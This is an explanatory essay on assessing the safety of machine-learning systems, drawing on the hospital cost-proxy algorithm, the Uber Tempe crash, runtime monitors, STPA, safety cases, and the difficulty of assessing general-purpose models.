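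Real errors are seldom independent. Depending on how they overlap, the model could meet the need in 75% to 85% of cases. If the reception staff had mislabelled one booking in five at random, no model could predict those mistakes from a photograph, and even an ideal one would match only about 80% of the held-back labels. A model that matches 95% must have learned a pattern in the mistakes, such as the 6 mm rule, and it repeats the label's mistake on at least 150 of the 200 wrongly labelled lesions.

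More data of the same kind doesn't help. Testing on ten times as many photographs would make the 95% estimate more precise but wouldn't change the 77%. If the clinic retrains the model every year on new bookings, each version will learn the 6 mm rule again, and the managers may mistake the steady scores for reliability. OpenAI had a related problem with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew, because users' ratings influenced both the training and the A/B test.

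### Health costs in place of health needs

In a well-documented case from American hospitals, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that selects patients with complex health needs for a care programme, which gives them dedicated nurses and extra appointments (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can rarely study these products closely, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and prediction target, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

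Health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Benefit is hard to predict because it depends on how the same patient would do with and without that care, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Because need is also hard to measure, the developers trained the algorithm to predict each patient's care costs for the following year, which they could look up in insurance claims. The target had therefore changed from benefit to need, and then from need to cost, before anyone trained a model.

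Cost was a reasonable choice in some ways, because sicker people generally cost more to treat and the care programme was partly meant to save money. The rest of the industry also used it. The Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted costs, so a hospital that relied on its evaluation would have had no warning of the problem with using cost.

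The algorithm did well on that measure. Black patients with the median risk score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients with the same score cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The developers had also left race out of the inputs. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health instead. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of scores. Black patients at that threshold had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

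The difference arose because a Black patient generated about $1,801 less in costs per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the causes, an algorithm that predicts costs accurately has to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient.

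Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to measure the effect on enrolment. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation only calculated the size of the disparity. The hospital did not enrol patients this way, and a better prediction target would not necessarily close the whole gap.

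Obermeyer and colleagues tested that too, by training three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data, each with a different target. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model:

| Prediction target | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
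| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer who judged the models by avoidable costs would see little difference between the one trained to predict total costs (18.7%) and the one trained to predict chronic conditions (18.2%). Yet the share of Black patients was nearly twice as high when the target was chronic conditions. Developers could have defended any of the three targets, and they could not have learned from ordinary accuracy figures what they were choosing.

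Doctors had a chance to correct the mistake, because the hospital referred everyone who scored above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

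The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, an excess of 48,772 conditions. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer then kept the inputs and training process but changed the prediction target from cost to an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

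A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy for need. A condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it, so the count may understate illness among people who see doctors less. The laboratory results show a disparity in the same direction, so it was very likely real, but its exact size depends on how one measures health.

### A pedestrian away from the crossing

Developers can also leave out a requirement. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber was developing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

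The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For instance, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along the lane, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crossing. It could still predict from such a pedestrian's speed that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions.

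| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
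| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers were worried about false alarms, so they had designed it to hold off braking for one second while it checked the danger or the human operator took over. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. It sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually, but the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

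The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² every second. From 44 mph, it would have needed about 41 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in just over two seconds at that speed. The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, so the car could have stopped in time if the software had predicted, within three seconds of detecting her, that she would keep walking.

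Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads outside crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered such pedestrians. Uber trained operators to expect jaywalkers, but it did not make handling them a requirement for the software. An assessor who started from the hazard of a person in the road and followed the traceability record would have found nothing in the design about jaywalkers.

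Engineers could have written the missing requirements in a sentence or two. After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and so that it kept an object's past positions when its classification changed. Someone could have required the car to be cautious about a moving object whose classification keeps changing, even though nobody can specify every way a woman with a bicycle might look at night.

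The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the missing requirement. She was distracted by her phone and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB thinks that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk, its poor supervision of operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

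Another protection could have made up for the missing requirement. The car, a Volvo, came with its own emergency braking, but Uber switched this off during tests, partly because its radar and Uber's might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. The risk a missing requirement adds therefore depends on what else could prevent the harm.

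### How common are such mistakes?

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has classified accidents by the stage at which things went wrong. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) covers failures of control systems that led to harm such as crushing, amputations and gas releases. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents:

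| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

Inadequate specification was the largest category, but 44% of 34 is only 15 incidents. If the 34 incidents were a random sample of all such failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%. But the sample wasn't random, because HSE chose cases with obvious, preventable defects to raise awareness. The analysis is also unchanged from the 1995 edition, so it predates modern machine learning, although HSE maintains that the lessons still apply.

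Choosing one primary cause also takes judgement. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet outline a project to improve HSE's method in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. They accept that an engineer and a usability expert might reach different but equally valid conclusions about the same incident. Hindsight probably favours specification, because after an accident somebody can nearly always write the requirement that would have prevented it. The figures also can't show how much a poor specification raises the risk, because HSE would need to know how many systems with poor specifications never caused an accident.

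Evidence about machine-learning teams comes mostly from interviews and case studies, and more of it concerns projects that disappointed their owners than accidents. INFORMS's *Asking the Right Questions* (2026), an opinion article published by a professional society for analytics, argues that projects usually fail because people skip discussions about the problem, the users and the working conditions. Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists during development, but clinics in Thailand had older cameras, uneven lighting and unreliable internet connections. The model rejected many of their images as ungradable, and nurses had to take them again. In another case, a retailer's executives could not agree on what "personalization" meant, so nobody could run a controlled test of whether the system achieved it.

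INFORMS adds no new data, but a field study looked directly at how developers learn what users need. Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025) describes how three researchers spent four years with software developers at a multinational fashion company and compared two of their projects. The same team worked on both:

| | Distributing products to shops | Improving shops' ratio of sales to payroll costs |
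|---|---|---|
| People who knew the work | About ten specialists with one boss | Nearly 200 shop managers with various bosses |
| Importance to those people | Central to their job | Often a side issue |
| The task | Much the same for everyone | Different in every shop |
| Result | Success | Failure |

The successful project came first, so the team's growing experience doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers picked the two projects because they illustrated success and failure well, and the projects differed in several ways. The second may have failed because the developers couldn't find out what the managers needed, or because no single tool could have suited 200 different shops. Better requirements gathering would have helped either way, since it could have shown them early on that they should narrow the project. The researchers suggest the developers might have started with the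 10 or 20 worst-performing shops.

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) draws on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. According to TechSpot, the most common cause of failure they gave was that people misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* repeats RAND's example of managers who ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. The managers want the most profitable price, but the developers assume they want to sell as many items as possible. To use invented numbers, suppose the product costs $6 to make. At $8 the company sells 1,000 and makes a $2,000 profit, and at $12 it sells 600 and makes a $3,600 profit. A model that predicted both sales figures perfectly would still recommend $8 if its developers had designed it to maximise the number sold.

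Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* warns that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management roles, so they may have blamed leaders too readily. Developers who received a vague request could also have asked more questions.

RAND is often credited with the figure that 80% of AI projects fail, but it took that number from other research. Such figures should be read with caution. Podcast host Robert Wiblin found that the widely repeated claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail misrepresented its source. In the underlying survey, 80% of companies had never piloted a custom AI tool. Of those that had, a quarter reported success within six months by a very demanding standard.

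Even an accurate failure rate would be a poor measure of danger. A company that abandons a useless pricing tool loses money, but the tool does no further harm. The hospital algorithm would not have been counted as a failed project, because it predicted what its developers had built it to predict and health systems across the country relied on it.

### Can developers know the requirements before they build?

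Some developers would object that more work at the start won't help, because people learn what they need only by building something and trying it. The hospital case partly supports them. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem by studying an algorithm already in use, and they write that producing better labels takes "the capacity to iterate and experiment". Correcting most of the mistake was also fairly easy for the manufacturer, which changed the target and kept the rest. But the correction did not make up for the extra care that patients had already missed.

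ITPro reports that many of RAND's interviewees found agile development, in which teams build software in short stages called sprints, a poor fit for AI projects. Nobody can predict how long it will take to explore the data and run the first experiments, so the work often won't fit into a two-week sprint. RAND recommends that teams adapt the process to their work. It also wants leaders to make sure that technical staff understand the project's purpose, so RAND doesn't treat experimentation as a substitute for gathering requirements.

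Trial and error can't correct a wrong target if the developers judge every trial by that target. The clinic's team could build ten versions of the lesion program, score each against the bookings, and get about 95% every time. They need a measure of success that doesn't come from the bookings, such as biopsy results or a later check on how the patients fared.

They can make this comparison before training anything. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 cases has a 99% chance of including at least one wrong label (1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99). A sample of 100 would give the error rate to within about eight percentage points. A doctor could review 100 cases in a few days, provided the clinic has better evidence about them than the bookings.

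A mistake that affects one group of people is easy to miss in a small sample. About 12% of the patients in the hospital study were Black, so a random sample of 100 would have included around 12 of them. To see the disparity, somebody would have had to think of comparing the groups and collect enough cases from each. Patients or community doctors could have told the developers that some seriously ill people seldom get treatment, so low spending is a poor sign of good health. Developers can't find the right label through requirements gathering alone, but they can learn which comparisons to make.

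Some requirements must be set before data collection starts. In another of RAND's examples, an online shop records which links customers click but not which products were on the screen. If a team later wants to learn what customers like, it can't tell whether they rejected a product or never saw it. Experiments can't recover the missing information, so the shop has to start recording it and wait for new data.

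Developers also have to act on what they learn from trials. Uber had plenty of experience on the road, and some of its operators had seen pedestrians cross the road outside marked crossings, but its software still wasn't designed to account for them. The NTSB accepts that developers of self-driving cars work by trial and error and will encounter failures, so it concludes that they must anticipate dangerous ones and add protection before they test on public roads.

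How much developers can leave to experiment depends on how much harm a failed experiment could do. A shop can test a recommendation system on its customers and learn within a week that they dislike it. The builder of the blade machine can also learn from trials that operators wear gloves in winter or reach in from an unexpected side, but those trials need a dummy hand, or a light beam that stops the blade if the camera fails to.

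## What can engineers use in place of a complete specification?

Careful requirements gathering can tell the builder of the blade machine that operators wear gloves in winter, but not what every gloved hand looks like to a camera. Engineers have several substitutes for the missing specification, and each replaces only part of it. The National Academies would keep the V model and change the work at each stage:

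| Stage | Conventional component | Learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Left arm | Write requirements for each part | List the situations the system will meet, set an accuracy target for each, and write requirements for the training data |
| Bottom | Build the part | Collect the data, train the model and calibrate its probabilities |
| Right arm | Test against the written requirements | Measure errors separately in each situation, test the alarms for unfamiliar inputs, and look for shortcuts such as snow behind bears |

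A model is calibrated if it is right in 99% of the cases where it gives a probability of 99%. The National Academies want the verification team to collect its own data. They also suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement between their versions would be a sign that the requirements are valid.

### Narrowing the conditions

Engineers have less to specify if they limit where and when a system may operate. These limits are called the operational design domain. For the blade machine's camera, they might be indoor use, above a minimum brightness, with one operator at a time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a more exact domain for a function that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The aircraft must be 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away and on a descent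 path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with further limits on its sideways position and tilt. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight without fog or rain.

If the operating domain excludes night landings, an assessor can ignore them. But the domain is defined by flight conditions, such as position, tilt and weather, while the model receives images, and it is hard to tell whether an image falls within the domain. Dario and colleagues checked a collection of 12,212 training images against the limits on position and tilt and kept the 64% that met them. They couldn't check the weather because the collection doesn't record it.

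The system also has to detect when it has left its domain. Satellite positioning can show whether a car is on a motorway, but the car may need a learned camera system to recognise fog, and the National Academies warn that the camera system will make mistakes too. A system can encounter unfamiliar things even within its domain.

Waymo's low injury rates are consistent with the idea that a narrow domain improves safety. But Waymo has no comparable fleet that operates without one, so the rates don't show how much the narrow domain contributes.

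### Sharing out an allowance of errors

Within the domain, engineers can list scenarios and set an error limit for each. For a car, the scenarios might include turning across a pedestrian crossing or joining a motorway, in different weather. Testers can then judge whether the system passes by comparing its errors with these limits, even without a definition of a pedestrian.

Suppose a fleet of cars encounters a million people crossing the road each year (these numbers are invented). The engineers decide that the cameras may miss 100 of them, because radar and emergency braking would prevent nearly all the resulting collisions. That is one miss in 10,000, so the failure-free test needs 30,000 crossings. If the testers sample crossings as they occur, they might get 24,000 on dry days, 4,500 on dry nights and 1,500 in rain.

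The 1,500 crossings in rain rule out only a miss rate above one in 500. That uncertainty does little harm while rain accounts for 5% of crossings. But if the fleet moved to a city where the share was 30%, a camera that missed one person in 500 in rain would miss 600 people in rain for every million crossings in all weather.

The engineers can prevent this by giving each scenario its own share of the allowance. If scenario *i* has Nᵢ crossings a year and may have aᵢ misses, its miss rate must be no higher than

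pᵢ = aᵢ / Nᵢ

and the test needs about 3/pᵢ = 3Nᵢ/aᵢ crossings without a miss:

| Scenario | Crossings a year | Allowed misses | Highest acceptable miss rate | Crossings to test without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 800,000 | 60 | 1 in 13,333 | 40,000 |
| Dry night | 150,000 | 25 | 1 in 6,000 | 18,000 |
| Rain | 50,000 | 15 | 1 in 3,333 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 100 | | 68,000 |

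In the wetter city, a camera that met these limits would miss at most 90 people in the rain instead of 600. The engineers could see before the move that they needed a stricter limit.

They chose the shares to keep the number of tests low. If they had divided the 100 misses in proportion to the number of crossings, every scenario would have had a limit of one miss in 10,000 crossings and needed 30,000 tests, 90,000 in all. The total is smallest when Nᵢ/aᵢ² is the same for every scenario, because moving a small part of the allowance from one scenario to another then no longer reduces the number of tests. Each share is therefore proportional to the square root of the scenario's number of crossings, which gives roughly 60, 25 and 15 misses.

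Easier testing is a poor reason to tolerate more misses where they do more harm. The National Academies want lower error rates where the harm could be more severe. If a miss at night is twice as likely to kill, engineers could count it as two. The night allowance of 25 then permits only 12.5 misses, so the limit becomes one miss in 12,000 crossings and the test needs 36,000 crossings. Developers can apply the same weights in training, so that training no longer improves average performance by neglecting rare, dangerous cases.

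Even a camera with a tenth of the permitted miss rate in every scenario would have only a 41% chance of passing all three tests. Longer catalogues also require more tests. With 18 equally common scenarios and equal shares, each scenario would need 30,000 tests, or 540,000 in total.

A catalogue can also omit something important. If Uber had tested its software only on scenarios with people at marked crossings, no error limit would have revealed that the software couldn't handle people elsewhere. The National Academies accept that a car's surroundings are much less predictable than an industrial robot's, so a catalogue for the blade machine is more likely to be nearly complete.

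### Requirements for the data

Engineers can specify what the camera's training data must contain, even though they can't specify what the camera should learn from it. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers commonly use such data requirements as a partial specification. An assessor can check these requirements before anyone trains a model.

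Salay and Czarnecki recommend a technique from ordinary software testing, in which engineers divide the possible inputs into groups and sample from every combination. For the blade machine, four kinds of glove, three levels of light and five directions of approach give 60 combinations. At 500 images per combination, the builder needs 30,000. Salay and Czarnecki also want more examples of high-risk inputs, such as hands close to the blade.

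A large number of images can include little variety. After discarding the images outside their domain, Dario and colleagues had 7,868 left, but these showed only 27 runways. Images of the same runway are very similar, so they trained the model on 22 runways and kept the other five for checking it during development. If they had divided the images at random, they would have checked the model on runways that were also in its training data.

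Labels also need requirements. The National Academies advise developers to collect some data early and measure how often people label it wrongly. Doing so also helps them decide what to improve, since more images help if the model has seen too few examples, but not if the labels are wrong or the view is blocked.

Data requirements fail when nobody thinks of a relevant difference. If the builder lists gloves, light and direction but forgets tattoos, the collection can meet every requirement without containing a tattooed hand. A model can also learn a shortcut, such as relying on the background, from data that meet the requirements. Testers can look for this by changing an image's background and seeing whether the answer changes.

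### Rules that settle some of the answers

The background test relies on a partial specification. Nobody has defined a bear, but everyone agrees that a bear doesn't become a dog when the snow melts. Salay and Czarnecki call such a rule an invariant. If F is the model, I an image and g a change to the image, then

F(g(I)) = F(I)

For a pedestrian detector, g might shift the image one pixel to the right, add snow or change the season. Related rules require the answer to change in a particular way. For example, if a model marks the position of a hand, rotating the image by 90 degrees should rotate the mark too.

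These rules replace some of the missing pass marks. Testers can apply them to any number of unlabelled images, because they only need to compare two outputs from the same model. But a camera that always outputs "no hand" satisfies every rule, so testers still need some labelled images. They also have to decide how much they may alter an image, because darkening it enough hides the hand, and the output should then change.

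Image classifiers often break even the rule that a tiny change to the pixels must not alter the answer. RobustBench, a standard benchmark, measures the share of images that models still classify correctly after small changes designed to mislead them. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised that share much above 70%.

Other rules use context, such as that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin. Engineers can also build a rule into the finished system as a fallback. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that when a pedestrian detector's output is uncertain, the car should treat any object less than 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. Applying this rule to every object would be far too cautious, but it is reasonable for the few doubtful ones. The fallback depends on the detector's output being uncertain when it is wrong, and Mohseni and colleagues note that a network's probabilities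 don't fully represent its uncertainty.

### Do monitors detect unfamiliar inputs?

No catalogue or data set covers every situation, so engineers add monitors, such as novelty detectors, that check the system while it runs and trigger a fallback when something looks wrong. These monitors partly replace the assessor's assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones.

Current monitors often miss unfamiliar objects. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) tested several object detectors with various monitoring methods on images of objects outside the training categories. When the unknown objects resembled familiar ones, such as a zebra for a detector that knew horses, the systems identified about 14% of them as unknown. When the objects were very different from anything in the training data, the systems identified only 3% to 9%, depending on the method.

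The least familiar objects were the hardest to find because most of these monitors examine only what the detector has marked as an object. If the detector treats an unfamiliar object as background, the monitor has nothing to check. This did not show up in earlier tests because they left out unmarked objects. Engineers could make the detector mark more things, which would probably catch more unknown objects but also raise more false alarms.

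Dario and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake for their runway finder. They used three monitors:

- A domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and tilt against the stated limits.
- An unfamiliarity monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images.
- An error monitor looked for unusual activity inside the network.

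They tested the monitors on 2,212 images of 79 new runways. Without a monitor, the runway finder made a mistake on 20.2% of the images, by a fairly strict standard for locating the runway:

| Monitor | Mistakes caught, as a share of all images | Mistakes let through | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
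| Unfamiliarity | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Error | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught almost half of the mistakes, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the mistakes, so results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than results on all images. Dario and colleagues used deliberately simple methods and conclude that the false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

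The unfamiliarity monitor did better on some damaged images, but inconsistently. It rejected every image with heavy added noise, which was sensible because the runway finder failed on 82% of them. With a moderate blur like frosted glass, the runway finder failed on 39% of images, and the monitor caught fewer than one in six of those failures.

Part of the problem is that a model can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor directly on images in which a detector had or hadn't missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal activity with that of a general-purpose image model and raises an alarm if the two don't match.

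They set each monitor to reject about 5% of the images in which the person detector had found everyone. Without a monitor, the person detector found 64.3% of the people in a standard set of photographs. In the images that their monitor accepted, the person detector found 84.5% of the people. When standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs were used as monitors instead, it found only about 65% with each of the three tested.

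This is a large improvement, but the detector still missed about one in seven people in the accepted images. The gain was also smaller on unfamiliar kinds of images. In bad weather, the share of people found rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over weather and five unusual styles, such as cartoons and tattoos, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. The weather result matters more for driving because cars rarely need to detect figures drawn in styles like these.

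A monitor also needs a safe fallback. The blade can simply stop. A car that can't identify an object ahead can slow down, turn up its headlights and give the object plenty of room, as the National Academies suggest. An aircraft about to land has fewer options, so each false alarm could create a risk.

### What if the monitor is learned too?

A learned monitor has the same weaknesses as the model it checks, because its developers can't fully specify what counts as "unfamiliar" either. Engineers could add a second learned monitor to check the first, but they would have to assess that one too. The trials suggest that this objection is largely right about learned monitors.

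Some monitors don't need to learn, because the harm is often easier to specify than the task. *Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that learns to sort objects by watching a person. Engineers don't have to specify every movement it might learn, because a separate control keeps a protective distance between the robot and the person, and increases it when the robot moves quickly. Keeping that distance is a complete requirement that engineers can verify. However, a fast robot needs so much space that it may be hard to work beside.

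Morikawa and Matsubara explain how pairing a learned component with a simple safeguard fits conventional standards. Engineers give the safeguard the integrity level that the learned component would have needed. They then look for faults that could disable both or spread from one to the other. If the two are sufficiently independent, the engineers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, even though it still makes mistakes.

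The combined failure rate then depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the blade machine's camera misses one hand in 1,000 and a light beam fails once in 10,000 approaches. If these failures are independent, both happen together once in 10 million approaches. But if dust blocks both sensors once in 100,000 approaches, the combined failure rate is about one in 100,000, or 100 times higher. A more accurate camera would hardly lower that rate, because dust would still block both sensors.

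The robot arm has a similar weakness if its safeguard relies on the camera's learned model to locate the person. Camilli and colleagues note that poor light could make the model worse at recognising people, so engineers would need a separate sensor to measure the distance.

Simple safeguards work best when engineers can measure the danger directly and the system has a safe state. Neither is true of the skin-lesion program, because no simple sensor detects a dangerous lesion and withholding an answer doesn't make the patient safe. A doctor could examine every lesion independently, but then the clinic would save little by using the program.

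### Hazards in the whole control loop

Engineers need a way to find out which safeguards a system requires. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they treat an accident as a failure of control rather than the breakdown of a part. This avoids the difficulty of listing how each neuron in a network might fail. Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, describe four steps, which would look like this for the blade machine:

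1. The engineers name the loss, an injured hand, and the hazard, a moving blade within reach.
2. They draw the operator, the camera's program, the motor and the brake, with arrows for commands and feedback.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe. The program might not send "stop" when a hand approaches, or might send it too late. It might release the brake too soon. It might also stop the blade halfway through a cut, so that the operator reaches in to clear the material.
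4. They look for causes, such as a missed glove, an operator who habitually cancels alarms, or a program that gets no signal that the brake has worked.

The engineers then turn each unsafe command into a requirement. For instance, the brake must stay on until the operator has pressed a restart button out of reach of the blade.

STPA's developers say it finds more causes of accidents than older methods, but comparisons give this claim only mixed support. Heikkilä and colleagues had separate teams apply STPA and an older method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to driverless container carriers that share roads with lorries and pedestrians. The teams found mostly similar scenarios in a similar amount of time. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues also found that STPA and failure modes and effects analysis gave similar results for a car's collision-avoidance system.

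Heikkilä and colleagues did find one difference between HAZOP and STPA that matters for learned systems. In HAZOP, engineers look for departures from the intended behaviour, so the method doesn't help when that behaviour is itself dangerous. STPA helps in that case because it also covers systems that work exactly as designed.

In a trial of two methods on a medical robot, the results overlapped much less. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, examined a prototype that holds patients with little upper-body strength in position for breast X-rays. They used STPA and SHARD, a method based on HAZOP in which engineers ask what would happen if each step were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. The analyses led them to revise or add 27 safety requirements:

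| Method behind the requirement | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SHARD only | 13 | A request to stop must work whatever the control screen is showing |
| STPA only | 7 | The system must show when an automatic decision is still provisional |
| Both | 7 | X-rays stay locked until the patient is stable and ready and the radiographer has confirmed |

A team that used only STPA would have missed 13 of these requirements, and one that used only SHARD would have missed seven. The difference partly reflects how the researchers divided the work, since they used STPA mainly to study what patients and staff might do. The table also can't include requirements that both methods missed. Still, these gaps are a good reason to use more than one method.

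STPA takes a lot of work. A system with 20 commands has 80 combinations to examine in the third step alone, and each unsafe command can have several causes. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calls this growth a major limitation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) cites research in which STPA seemed useful for machine-learning products but too slow for rapid development, and developers often lacked the expertise to use it. Engineers also still have to measure how often the camera will miss a glove, because STPA doesn't estimate that rate.

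### Safety cases for learned components

Engineers can combine the substitutes in a safety case. Mohseni and colleagues report that earlier researchers divided the evidence for a learned component into four stages: data, training, verification and deployment. Hawkins and colleagues later added two stages before these in a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Developers first set the scope of the safety argument, then derive the component's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole system, which restores part of the traceability lost in training.

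UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, applies to the whole product. Developers must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, covering design decisions, risk assessments and tests, and they update this safety case as the product changes.

For the blade machine, the main claim might be that the blade will almost never be moving when a hand reaches it. To support this, the builder could claim that the camera misses at most one hand in 1,000, that the light beam fails at most once in 10,000 approaches, and that hardly anything can disable both. Each claim needs different evidence: 3,000 trials without a miss for the camera, failure records for the beam, and an analysis of shared causes such as dust. If the builder retrains the camera, an assessor can see that the trials no longer count but the beam's failure records still do.

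*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that without a systematic method for finding hazards, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers all the significant risks. Assessors also have to check whether the evidence supports each claim. For example, a developer of the runway finder could truthfully write that three independent kinds of monitor catch almost half of its mistakes. An assessor would need to ask about the images the monitors accept to learn that the runway finder still gets nearly 18% of them wrong.

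## How can a system with no fixed purpose be assessed?

Engineers can begin a safety case for the runway finder or the blade machine's camera by naming the one job it does, but a general-purpose language model has no single job. People may use the same model to draft a will, ask about a rash, mark an essay or write a program, and its developers will never hear from most of them. Assessors can't list everything people will ask of the model, so they can't list its hazards or write requirements to deal with them.

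Testing the most common uses helps, but it still leaves many conversations uncovered. If people start 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot, and assessors have examined the uses behind 99% of them, a million conversations a day still involve uses they haven't examined. A few of those may matter a great deal, such as a question about a rare illness.

Agents are even harder to assess because they choose their own steps. An engineer using STPA examines every command a controller can give, but an agent that writes and runs its own programs has no fixed list of commands. It could carry out even one clear task, such as freeing disk space, in thousands of ways.

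### Assessing one use at a time

Khlaaf argued in 2023 that nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model as such, because it has too many applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no standard method for assessing vehicles in general. Khlaaf proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a model. Assessors would borrow the operational design domain from driverless cars, where it means the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, and describe it under five headings.

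Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge notes, the summaries that patients and their family doctors receive when patients go home:

| Category | What assessors consider | Example for discharge notes |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field in which people use the system | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone who runs, checks or depends on the system, or whose data it uses | The hospital doctor who signs the note, the patient, the family doctor |
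| Vector | The part of the system through which harm could arise | A record that still contains an old list of medicines |
| Protected characteristics | Groups that the system could treat worse than others | Patients who spoke through an interpreter and have shorter records |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose | Confidential patient data |

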